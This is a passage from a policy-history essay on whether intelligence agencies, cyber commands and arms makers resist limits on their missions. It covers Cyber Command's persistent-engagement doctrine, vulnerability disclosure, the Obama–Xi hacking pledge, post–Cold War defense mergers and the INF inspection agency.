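In 1963 one chief dominated the Mossad, and it had no analysts who could contradict him. By 2015 it had its own research staff and competed with military intelligence, so its director would have found it harder to rely on a single frightening document.

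None of this explains why the Mossad and the army became so hostile to an agreement after Pardo and Eisenkot left, since their interests as organizations had hardly changed. By 2021, however, Iran was enriching uranium far beyond the old limits, and some of those limits were closer to expiring. The choice of leaders also mattered. Netanyahu had picked Cohen from his own office, and a prime minister who appoints the head of a service can choose someone more agreeable without changing the service's mission or budget.

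Neither of the services that carried out sabotage decided whether its government would reach a settlement. Ben-Gurion ended Harel's campaign by rejecting his advice. In September 2015 Senate Democrats blocked a vote to reject the Iran agreement, although Netanyahu had spoken against it before Congress. Trump abandoned the agreement three years later, while his own intelligence agencies were reporting that Iran was complying.

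## Offensive cyber agencies and limits on cyber operations

The Mossad's campaigns against Egypt and Iran each had a target, and the Israeli government could call them off. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, has a mission with no natural end. Since 2018 it has tried to confront rival hackers every day, in peacetime and often on foreign networks. Its closest partner, the National Security Agency (NSA), breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence. Chinese and Russian services do the same to the United States, often with help from contractors or criminals.

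All of these organizations would lose work if governments agreed to stay out of each other's networks. Governments have not come close to such an agreement, but they have tried narrower limits on keeping software flaws secret, stealing trade secrets and attacking civilian infrastructure.

### How Cyber Command grew

Cyber Command started work in 2010 at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA is based. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service*, the NSA supplied people and equipment to set it up. One officer leads both organizations, an arrangement officials call the dual hat. In 2012 the Pentagon began to build the command's operational arm, the Cyber Mission Force, which had 133 teams and about 6,200 people by 2018.

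The wider military cyber workforce is ten times as large. The GAO (2025), which audits the government for Congress, counted almost 440 Defense Department organizations for cyberspace operations, with about 61,000 staff and more than 9,500 contractors. Many of them defend or run the military's own networks. The department requested nearly $20.5 billion for cyberspace activities in fiscal 2027, about 36 percent more than the year before, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Cyber Command's request for its main AI program rose from $5 million to $138 million in one year, though the command expects to need $47 million by fiscal 2030.

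The command's freedom to act also grew. A 2012 directive from President Obama had required presidential approval for operations with significant consequences. In August 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which let him delegate "well-defined authorities" for urgent operations to the secretary of defense. Congress waited more than 17 months to see the document, according to MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy*.

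Legislators then helped protect the delegation. When the Biden administration considered tightening approvals, the chairmen of a congressional commission on cyber strategy urged it not to. In their letter, they credited the new process with limiting Russian interference in the 2018 and 2020 elections (WisPolitics, *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*). One of them, Representative Mike Gallagher, repeated the appeal in May 2022 (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher*, 2022).

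### Persistent engagement

The command calls its doctrine persistent engagement. Two political scientists, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, supplied much of the theory. Harknett had spent 2016 as a scholar in residence at the command. They argued that deterrence fails in cyberspace because most intrusions are too small to provoke retaliation, even though the losses add up to something serious. They concluded that a defender has to keep finding hackers where they work, exposing their tools and disrupting their operations before they reach American networks.

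Cyber Command is in "daily contact" with hostile hackers, according to the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026). Rudd leads both the command and the NSA. In 2025 the command sent teams on more than two dozen "hunt forward" missions, in which a foreign government invites Americans to look for intruders on its networks. Rudd also told senators that his force met its readiness standards but was "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment".

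An agreement to limit cyber operations would threaten this mission more than a missile treaty threatens a missile force. A missile can sit in its silo for years and still work, but access to a network decays because the owner updates the software, replaces machines or notices the intruder. Hackers who want to disrupt a system in a crisis have to get in beforehand and keep renewing their access. If two states banned peacetime intrusions, each side's access would soon be useless and its specialists would lose practice.

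The theory also leaves little room for a signed agreement, because Fischerkeller and Harknett expect rivals to learn each other's limits through repeated contact. They may be right, but the doctrine needs a test of when to stop. Without one, the command can cite a decline in attacks as evidence that engagement works and an increase as a reason for more of it. In 2019, Jason Healey of Columbia University proposed that the government measure whether the policy was reducing hostile activity.

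The dual hat hides a conflict of interest between the NSA and Cyber Command. The NSA usually wants to stay in a network undetected to gather intelligence, and an attack through the same opening tends to expose its access. In 2008, according to the Washington Post, military hackers shut down an extremist website that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to gather intelligence, over the CIA's objections. A spy agency can therefore favor limits on attacks while opposing limits on spying.

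### Which software flaws to disclose

An agency that discovers an unknown flaw in common software can tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, including the agency's targets. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into those targets' systems. The NSA faces this choice constantly because it both spies on foreign networks and protects American ones.

In 2010 the government set up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies jointly review each flaw. It was largely dormant until 2014, when the White House revived it and said the process would favor disclosure. Admiral Michael Rogers, then about to take over the NSA, told senators that disclosure was the default. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. It did not say how serious the undisclosed flaws were or how long it had used the others before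 disclosing them.

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a stolen NSA tool that exploited one of the flaws the agency had kept secret. The NSA had reportedly used the tool for more than five years. It warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft issued a fix in March, but many organizations had not installed it. In May North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. In June the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, used it in an attack that cost companies around the world about $10 billion.

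That August Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, argued against disclosing every flaw, noting that the victims could have installed the fix and saying that full disclosure would amount to "unilateral disarmament". In November the White House published the rules of the process, which gave the Commerce Department, Homeland Security and others seats on the review board and left the NSA as its secretariat. A bill to put Homeland Security in charge of the board never passed.

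Whether Ledgett was right depends partly on how often someone else finds the same flaw. If the yearly chance is p, and it stays constant, the share of flaws that nobody else has found after t years is

(1 − p)^t

A 2017 RAND study of more than 200 secret flaws estimated p at about 5.7 percent. Another study that year, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimated it at 15 to 20 percent. The last row of the table is a hypothetical case in which AI makes rediscovery much faster.

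| Chance of rediscovery per year | Still exclusive after 1 year | Still exclusive after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% |
| 15% | 85% | 44% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |

Keeping a flaw for five years is a reasonable gamble at RAND's rate but close to reckless at 50 percent, because at that rate a rival will almost certainly have found it too. The public cannot check what the review board assumes. In its first public count, for 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws but did not say how many it kept.

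The NSA thus accepted the limit in principle and kept a central role in running it. Chinese law, by contrast, has since September 2021 required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found that the ministry shares these reports with the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency.

### The Obama–Xi pledge

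In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, or knowingly support such hacking. The promise did not cover other kinds of spying.

The pledge did not limit the NSA, which had always denied stealing secrets for American firms. Four days later, a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, if he was optimistic that the agreement would end Chinese hacking. Clapper said "no". Chinese hackers had recently stolen the personnel records of more than 21 million Americans, but Clapper refused to condemn this as an attack. He remarked that people who live in glass houses shouldn't throw rocks. American spies did the same kind of thing, and he didn't want a rule against it.

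Commercial hacking did decline. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China and found that their active break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By then the United States had indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking, and Xi was fighting corruption and preparing to reorganize the army. A year after the summit, a China-US Focus article concluded that nobody could tell how much of the drop the pledge had caused.

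The lull did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two employees of a Chinese company who, they said, also worked for a regional bureau of the Ministry of State Security. By then the army had reduced its commercial hacking, and the ministry and its contractors were doing more of it. The pledge may have helped to weaken the army's role, but the demand for stolen technology remained and the ministry was ready to meet it.

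Contractors made restraint harder. In February 2024 someone leaked the files of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. American prosecutors later said it had worked with at least 43 police and state security bureaus and charged them $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. It also hacked some targets on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. A company like that earns nothing when the hacking stops, although it has no threat to exaggerate and no say over treaties.

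### The United Nations talks

In 1998 Russia first asked the UN to discuss the security of information systems, and it has long wanted a binding treaty. The United States preferred to apply existing law and add voluntary norms. In 2015 a group of experts from twenty countries, including Russia, the United States and China, agreed on eleven norms. One was that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

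That December, hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. American prosecutors later blamed GRU officers. Russia's diplomats kept asking for a treaty, much as Soviet diplomats had defended the biological weapons ban while the army broke it. The parallel is imperfect because the UN norm was voluntary and Russia was already fighting in Ukraine.

The experts failed to agree in 2017, partly over how the right of self-defense applies to hacking. Russia then won support for a separate forum open to all UN members. Both groups reached agreement in 2021, and in July 2025 the open forum agreed to replace itself with a permanent mechanism. The mechanism will hold regular meetings and review its work every five years, but it has no inspectors and no power to punish anyone.

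Neither the NSA nor Cyber Command has published a position on these talks. The best clue to their views is a March 2020 speech at a Cyber Command conference by Paul Ney, the Pentagon's top lawyer. Ney said the department did not think international law generally prohibited operations on another state's networks without its consent, if they stayed below the level of force or coercion. Persistent engagement depends on that reading. But an offensive mission does not always lead to a permissive view of the law. The French defense ministry, which has its own offensive cyber command, published the opposite view in 2019, that an unauthorized intrusion into French systems can violate France's sovereignty.

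### Whether the agencies exaggerated the threat

In 2011 Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, published "Loving the Cyber Bomb?", the best-known charge of threat inflation in this field. They compared the warnings of cyberwar to the case for invading Iraq and found that officials and experts kept predicting catastrophe without evidence that anyone could check. They also saw a "cyber-industrial complex" forming. One of their examples was Mike McConnell, a former NSA director. When he wrote in 2010 that the United States was losing a cyberwar, he was an executive at Booz Allen Hamilton, which sold cybersecurity services to the government.

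The charge was fair given the evidence that was public in 2011. Brito and Watkins asked the government to declassify more and to stop lumping together vandalism, crime, spying and war. The worst predictions have not come true, since no cyberattack has caused mass deaths. But later attacks were much more serious than a skeptic in 2011 might have expected. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a war.

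The Volt Typhoon intrusions were real, although American spy agencies had an interest in the threat. Private companies found the intrusions independently, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials indirectly acknowledged them at a private meeting in December 2024. China's official computer virus center claimed that the agencies had invented Volt Typhoon to get more money from Congress and the renewal of Section 702, a law that lets them collect foreigners' communications from American companies. The agencies did want both, and Rudd was still telling senators in 2026 that there was "no substitute" for Section 702.

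AI has strengthened the case for alarm. In 2026 Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". That comparison leaves out defensive uses, because the same model can find flaws for defenders to fix, which a warhead cannot do. The evidence supports the warning about faster attacks much better than it supports the analogy.

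### The NSA and Mythos

Early in 2026, the Pentagon banned Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" because the company would not allow some military uses of its models. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos by April despite the ban, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament", the phrase Ledgett had used nine years earlier about disclosing flaws.

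The intelligence agencies also had a practical reason to use Mythos, because it worked on older Nvidia chips and they lacked enough of the newest ones to run other companies' latest models on their secret networks. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles personally approved the arrangement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The contract being negotiated barred the model from processing Americans' data, so the NSA was apparently willing to accept the kind of limit the Pentagon had refused. Anthropic also placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

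In July the Air Force ordered its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by September 1, but a month later it told them to wait. It linked the pause to Anthropic's lawsuits, and a Pentagon official called the pause temporary and the ban absolute. The NSA's needs probably made the ban harder to enforce, but nobody has shown that they caused the pause. By the time of the pause, nearly all the military systems that had used Anthropic's older model had switched to competitors. In September an appeals court upheld the ban (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

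The NSA therefore won an exception for itself but did not change the policy. Even that exception was fragile. In June, parts of the agency lost access to a newer version after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Cyber Command's chief AI officer said it was instead building systems that could run any company's model, even a Chinese one, with "no politics".

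### Why the limits stayed narrow

None of the limits that governments have accepted on cyber operations restricts ordinary spying or prevents them from preparing for cyberwar. One would expect this if the agencies were protecting their missions, but other explanations would also account for it.

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, attribute the lack of agreements to the technology. Nobody can count malicious programs or destroy them for good, and their effects change faster than diplomats can negotiate. An inspector would need access to all of a government's networks, which no government would allow. Even if a state detected cheating, it would have to prove who was responsible and find a proportionate punishment. Borghard and Lonergan both worked at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, so they had a stake in the issue, but these obstacles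 would exist no matter who pointed them out.

Secrecy also makes cyber operations harder to limit by agreement. A state can show a rival its missiles and then bargain over them, but if it reveals how it gets into the rival's power grid, the rival will close the opening and leave the state with nothing to trade.

Political leaders also want to keep the option of cyber operations, whatever their agencies advise. American presidents ordered Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, and Trump delegated more authority for cyber operations in 2018. In Russia, the FSB, the domestic security service, arrested members of a ransomware gang in January 2022 after American requests. Cooperation on such crimes collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, for reasons largely unrelated to the FSB's budget.

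The American process for disclosing security flaws needs no foreign inspectors, so the difficulty of verification cannot explain why the government keeps some flaws secret. A better explanation is the value of the intelligence those flaws provide, which both the NSA and the president want. The difficulty of verification does much more to explain the lack of a treaty on cyberweapons. A German study covered in Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* suggests restricting how states use cyberweapons instead of the weapons themselves. The 2015 pledge took that approach, and private companies could roughly monitor it by counting break-ins.

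There is no public record of the NSA or Cyber Command blocking an agreement that a president wanted. This is weak evidence that they do not resist limits, because their advice is secret and no president has asked them to give up much. They may have reasons to support some limits as well as to oppose them. A paper from the Wilson Center, a Washington research organization, argued for negotiating some limits with Russia partly because the United States could not recruit enough people to meet the threat.

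An agreement could also give the NSA more to do. Borghard and Lonergan consider using spies to monitor compliance, as satellites did for nuclear treaties, but unlike a satellite, which only takes pictures, a spy has to break into the network. The NSA would be the obvious agency to do this. Cyber Command might have to stop its disruptive operations while the NSA stayed inside the same Russian or Chinese networks as a monitor, and neither country could reliably tell whether the NSA was checking compliance or preparing an attack.

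## The arms industry after the Cold War

American arms makers lost their main enemy between 1989 and 1991, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union broke up. The cyber agencies have never had such a loss. If the military-industrial complex that Eisenhower warned about could prolong a sense of threat to protect its income, it had good reason to do so then.

U.S. defense spending peaked at 6.6 percent of gross national product in 1986, according to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025), and was under 3 percent by the late 1990s. Gansler (2007) wrote in *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* that the defense budget fell by $100 billion and weapons purchases by 60 percent.

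Estimates of the jobs lost vary. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998) gives more than 2 million in the industry alone. Gholz and Sapolsky (1999), in *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry*, reach 2 million only by including soldiers and civil servants, and elsewhere they put contractors' losses at more than a million. They also considered this the gentlest drawdown after any American war. Contractors still employed 2.1 million people on defense work in 1999, 400,000 more than at the Cold War low in 1976.

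### Why the industry could not stop the cuts

Arms companies had a lot to lose from cuts in military spending. By 1985 the military accounted for 66 percent of American aircraft production and 93 percent of shipyard work. Spending began to fall in the late 1980s, when Congress was worried about the budget deficit, and the Soviet collapse then removed the best argument for restoring it. Spending fell 17 percent under President George H. W. Bush and almost 8 percent more in Bill Clinton's first budget.

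Two treaties limited weapons that U.S. arms makers produced. The Senate approved the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe by 90 votes to 4, and START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, by 93 to 6. As far as the public record shows, arms makers did not campaign seriously against either. Their income depended on the defense budget, which the treaties did not set.

In public, the companies talked more about jobs than about enemies. The Pentagon did more than they did to define a new threat. In 1993 it decided to prepare for two regional wars at nearly the same time, against countries such as Iraq and North Korea. Critics thought it was playing up smaller enemies to replace the Soviet Union. Assuming the worst in two distant regions at once resembles one of Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation, although an enemy might well attack while American forces were fighting elsewhere.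 Even this plan could not justify a budget as large as those of the Cold War.

Owners of arms companies could also sell their defense businesses. Ford, IBM and General Electric did so. General Dynamics sold its missile, fighter and space-launch businesses and returned much of the money to its shareholders. A government agency cannot sell its mission and distribute the proceeds, so its leaders have more reason to defend that mission.

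Arms makers were much better at saving particular weapons than at protecting the whole defense budget. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney wanted to eliminate programs, but Congress kept several alive, including the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Clinton mostly slowed programs down instead of canceling them. A few determined legislators could save a factory, but protecting the whole budget would have required a national majority that still felt threatened.

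### Paying companies to merge

In 1993 Les Aspin, Clinton's defense secretary, invited the heads of the largest contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. When Norman Augustine of Martin Marietta asked why they were there, Aspin told him that he would find out in 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it, as Augustine recalled in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023). Aspin's deputy, William Perry, then told the executives that the budget could no longer support so many companies and encouraged them to merge. Augustine named the dinner the Last Supper.

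The Pentagon also helped pay for the mergers. In July 1993 John Deutch, who was in charge of buying weapons, decided to let companies charge the government for merger costs. Brookings' *Merger Mania* reports that he acted after the heads of Martin Marietta, Lockheed, Loral and Hughes pressed Perry. Critics called the policy "payoffs for layoffs". Lockheed Martin alone expected at least $1 billion for its merger.

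The policy saved money. GAO's *Defense Restructuring Costs* (1997) found that in five mergers the government got back nearly $2 for every dollar it paid, mostly through lower overhead. But the companies closed few of the factories that assembled weapons. *Eliminating Excess Defense Production* (Gholz and Sapolsky, Issues in Science and Technology, 1997) noted that Northrop, Grumman and Vought made aircraft structures in nine plants before they combined, and all nine were still open afterward.

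Gholz and Sapolsky blamed this partly on the money going mostly to the companies, which left workers and local officials with good reason to lobby against closures. They proposed that the government buy out the workers and their towns as well. The existing policy made side payments to the owners, who could already sell, and did little for the people most likely to resist.

Perry's invitation probably mattered less than its reputation suggests. American companies in many industries were merging at the time, so the new policy may not have caused the increase in defense mergers. GAO's *Defense Industry Consolidation* (1994) counted four large mergers in the 16 months before 1994 and five in the first seven months of that year. Mullins cites two statistical studies. One concluded that defense firms would have consolidated without the Pentagon's approval, and the other found that their mergers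 followed the general merger wave more closely than they followed defense spending. In 1998 the government changed course and blocked a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

### Exports and civilian goods

Foreign customers replaced some of the lost orders. In September 1992, during his reelection campaign, Bush went to the Texas factory that made F-16 fighters and announced the sale of 150 of them to Taiwan. Nine days later he went to the F-15 factory in St. Louis and announced the sale of 72 to Saudi Arabia. In 1995 Clinton made the health of the arms industry an official consideration in approving exports.

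Few large contractors managed defense conversion, the move of factories and workers from military to civilian production. In *Dismantling the Cold War Economy* (1992), Ann Markusen and Joel Yudken argued that decades of military work had separated these firms from ordinary markets. Their engineers were used to pursuing performance at almost any cost, and their sales staff were used to dealing with a single customer. Markusen and Yudken wanted the government to plan the transition and direct research toward civilian needs. Clinton funded some joint military and civilian research, but Congress soon ended the main program.

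Arms makers already had a discouraging record in commercial markets before 1990. General Dynamics lost so much on an airliner in the early 1960s that it needed a fighter contract to avoid bankruptcy. Lockheed needed government loan guarantees after building its own airliner a decade later. Shipyards faced an even wider gap between military and commercial work, because a warship cost $1 billion or more and a commercial tanker about $40 million. Smaller suppliers did better, since many of them had always sold to both markets. The best-known success at a large contractor was DirecTV, a satellite television service that Hughes launched in 1994 using technology it already sold commercially.

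### Conversion in Russia and China

Soviet arms factories had a head start in converting to civilian production, because they already made nearly all of the country's television sets. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a conversion program in 1988. In 1992, however, Russia cut its arms purchases by about two-thirds, just as inflation destroyed consumers' savings and better imported goods arrived. Many factories kept workers on the books without paying them. Some plants did convert, and Gholz and Sapolsky mention ones that switched to milking machines and diapers. But it was harder to sell new products at a profit than to find them, and civilian output from the defense plants fell along with military output. Sales of fighters to China and India kept some of the best factories in business.

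The Soviet arms industry had far more political power than the American one, and some of its leaders tried to keep the Soviet Union from breaking up. Oleg Baklanov, who had supervised the industry for the Communist Party, was one of the eight leaders of the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. They acted mainly to save the Soviet state, but Baklanov's industry also depended on that state for money, and it lost its power when the state collapsed.

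In China, Deng Xiaoping decided by the mid-1980s that a major war was unlikely. He cut the army by a million soldiers and told arms factories to earn their income from civilian goods. Civilian products rose from under a tenth of the defense industry's output in 1979 to more than three-quarters in the mid-1990s. Factories that had made guns and tanks began making motorcycles and minivans for people who had never been able to buy them.

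China's program worked better than Russia's because Deng started it in a growing economy and gave the factories years to adapt. Even so, many of them lost money and depended on state loans. China also kept its ability to make weapons, and its military budget grew rapidly from the 1990s on. Deng revised the official view of the threat before cutting weapons orders. There is little sign that the arms industry could have made him set the orders first and then fit the view of the threat to them.

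### The follow-on imperative

The political scientist James Kurth's theory of the "follow-on imperative" could explain why American factories stayed open. In *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement*, Kurth (1972) argued that when a large production line is about to finish one weapon, the government orders another from it that is more advanced but similar in structure. The line therefore influences what the government buys and when, whatever the enemy is doing.

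In testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977), Kurth identified four production lines that were running out of work and described what he expected to happen, so his predictions can be checked against later events.

| Production line | Work ending | What Kurth expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell | B-1 bomber | Space shuttle work as partial compensation | Shuttle work, then 100 B-1Bs from 1981 |
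| Boeing | Minuteman III missile | The MX missile or a cruise missile | A cruise missile in 1980 |
| Lockheed-Georgia | Changes to C-5A and C-141 transports | Pressure to make the C-5A launch missiles | Longer C-141s, then 50 C-5Bs from 1982 |
| Vought | A-7 attack plane | Pressure to allow exports | No new aircraft of its own |

Three of the four production lines got similar work within about five years, which supports the theory. But the defense budget grew by 40 percent between 1980 and 1985, so most arms makers would have received something anyway. *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* (Kurth 1984) acknowledged that the theory could not easily explain MIRVs, the multiple warheads that SALT I left unlimited.

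Sapolsky and Gholz argued in *The Defense Monopoly* that what Kurth described happened after the Cold War rather than during it. During the Cold War, the armed services could let a company fail if it displeased them. Curtiss-Wright was the country's second-largest manufacturer in 1945, but it nearly disappeared during the Korean War buildup because the Air Force and Navy were tired of its demands for subsidies. After the Cold War, a poor choice of weapon no longer seemed dangerous, so Congress could choose weapons for the jobs they provided. Every production line for military aircraft, helicopters and major warships that was open when the Cold War ended was still open a decade later. In the mid-1990s the United States had about 16,000 main battle tanks, while by Gholz and Sapolsky's count its active divisions needed 2,100.

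Kurth himself thought his theory had become weaker. In his encyclopedia entry *Military-Industrial Complex*, written in the late 1990s, he pointed out that the government had let Grumman go out of business. Sapolsky and Gholz counted assembly lines, while Kurth looked at companies and how much work they had. A line that makes a handful of planes a year under a new owner is still open, but it provides little work.

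Later orders fit the theory only in part. Sapolsky and Gholz expected the government to split production of the next fighter between Boeing and Lockheed Martin, but in 2001 Lockheed Martin won all of it. In 2009 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to stop buying the F-22, although Lockheed Martin had spread the work across 44 states. But foreign sales and new American orders kept Boeing's two fighter lines in St. Louis going past 2016 and 2018, when, according to an article from the Peace Economy Project, their orders were due to run out. In 2025 Boeing won the contract for the Air Force's next fighter, the F-47, which it will also build in St. Louis.

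### Votes for weapons made at home

In a 1990 article, "Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints", James Lindsay tested whether members of Congress vote for strategic weapons made in their own districts, as they should if Congress keeps factories open for the jobs. Local economic benefits had only a marginal effect on the votes, and members' general views on policy explained them much better.

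*Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* confirms that most research agrees with Lindsay but argues that this research defines economic interest too narrowly. A district may gain from the wider aims of American foreign policy even if it makes no weapons. Its voters may then elect someone whose ideology suits those interests, and a statistical test will attribute that member's votes to ideology rather than to the district's economic interests.

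Lindsay also chose a kind of weapon on which members were most likely to have strong opinions, since nuclear missiles divided liberals from conservatives. Hardly anyone has ideological views about cargo planes. A 1998 GAO report, quoted in POGO's *Taxpayers Carry Load*, found that Congress had ordered all but five of the C-130 transports, built by Lockheed in Georgia, that were bought for the National Guard and Reserve over 21 years. The Nation's *Lockheed Martin’s Herculean Efforts to Profit From Defense Spending* recounts that Senator John McCain predicted "a C-130 for every schoolyard in America". Members usually add such planes in committee, so a study of recorded votes would miss them.

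### The lobby for NATO enlargement

Critics of the arms industry often say that it pushed NATO to expand into Eastern Europe to sell weapons there. The claim has some basis. In 1996 Bruce Jackson, an executive at Lockheed Martin, helped found the U.S. Committee to Expand NATO and became its president. He said he did this as a private citizen. New members would have to make their forces compatible with NATO's, so his employer could expect to sell them fighters.

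But the important decisions came earlier. Lech Wałęsa of Poland and Václav Havel of the Czech Republic had been asking for NATO membership, and both pressed Clinton for it in April 1993. In January 1994 Clinton said in Prague that the question was no longer whether NATO would take new members but when and how. His national security adviser, Anthony Lake, was the main supporter of enlargement inside the government. The Pentagon, which bought most of the industry's weapons, wanted to go more slowly, and Perry tried to persuade Clinton to wait.

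The committee may have helped in the Senate, which approved the admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to NATO by 80 votes to 19 in 1998. At least 15 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it. Many supporters had other reasons to vote for it, including the wishes of Polish American voters and the belief that membership would protect new democracies.

American arms makers lobbied for NATO enlargement and hoped to profit from it, but the evidence that they caused it is weak. They also profited less than they had hoped. Poland bought 48 F-16s from Lockheed Martin in 2003, but Hungary and the Czech Republic leased Swedish fighters.

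### Spending since 2001

American military spending more than doubled in the ten years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, before adjusting for inflation. Arms makers had tried and failed to restore military budgets in the decade before the attacks, and they did not create the threat from al-Qaeda. Some of the new money bought fighters and submarines that were of little use against terrorists. This history suggests that a widely accepted threat determines roughly how much the country spends, while contractors and legislators have more influence over what it buys.

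The industry lost another large budget fight soon afterward. In 2011 Congress set spending limits, with automatic cuts to follow if the parties could not agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. The Aerospace Industries Association, the main trade group, warned that the cuts would eliminate about a million jobs. The cuts took effect in March 2013.

Military spending rose again as China grew stronger and Russia invaded Ukraine, and it reached about $1 trillion in fiscal 2026. CNAS (2026), a research organization in Washington, published a count of more than 20 plants that Lockheed Martin was opening or upgrading that year, along with the explanation that companies invest when the government commits to long-term purchases. This argument suits a company seeking long contracts, but it fits the timing. As a share of the economy, spending is still not far above its level in the late 1990s.

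Public opinion also affects the size of the defense budget. In *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, Bartels (1991) estimated that popular demand for a stronger military added about $17 billion to the Pentagon's budget for 1982. This supports the view that budgets respond to fear, but it doesn't show where the fear came from. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Members of Team B and their allies had also spent several years warning Americans that the Soviets were seeking superiority, so people with an interest in the threat may have shaped opinion well before Congress voted on the budget.

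## Paying weapons agencies and scientists to verify and dismantle

Arms makers lost business when the Cold War ended, but the agreements that ended it also created work: counting missiles, cutting them up, guarding what remained and checking that the other side was doing the same. Governments gave much of this work to soldiers, weapons scientists and defense contractors, so disarmament could now support some of the people who had made a living from the arms race.

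### An inspection agency inside the Pentagon

In December 1987 President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. American inspectors could visit 130 Soviet sites, and Soviet inspectors could visit 31 American ones. The United States had no organization to do this, so in January 1988 Reagan told the Defense Department to create the On-Site Inspection Agency. Planners thought the work might take up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

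The agency belonged to the Pentagon, but other departments helped run it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency chose the principal deputy director, the State Department chose another deputy, and the FBI chose a third to guard against spying. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sat on the executive committee. Most of the organizations that might have objected to foreign inspectors therefore had a part in managing them.

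Several of the first American inspectors came from units that operated the missiles the treaty abolished. The head of the Soviet inspectorate, General Vladimir Medvedev, described his people as "mainly missilemen". The treaty thus gave new work to a few of the officers whose weapons it destroyed.

Inspections under the INF Treaty began on July 1, 1988. The United States also stationed inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union stationed its own outside a rocket motor plant in Utah, to monitor what came through the gates. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that Votkinsk was still making the SS-25, a permitted missile large enough to hide a banned SS-20. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

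The On-Site Inspection Agency grew with each new agreement, according to figures in its own publication, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997).

| Date | Staff | Main work added |
|---|---|---|
| February 1988 | 40 | INF inspections |
| End of 1990 | 241 | Monitoring nuclear tests, visiting chemical weapons sites |
| End of 1991 | 517 | Preparing to inspect conventional and long-range nuclear forces, supporting UN inspectors in Iraq |
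| End of 1996 | Over 840 | Inspecting those forces, planning observation flights, checking American aid to Russia, helping inspectors in Bosnia |

The agency gained staff when rivals signed agreements, and it did not need a larger Soviet threat to grow. The Air Force had the opposite incentive during the missile gap. The agency also found work that no treaty required. In 1992 it distributed food and medicine in the former Soviet Union, because it had so many Russian speakers, and it began advising American companies on how to keep their secrets from foreign inspectors.

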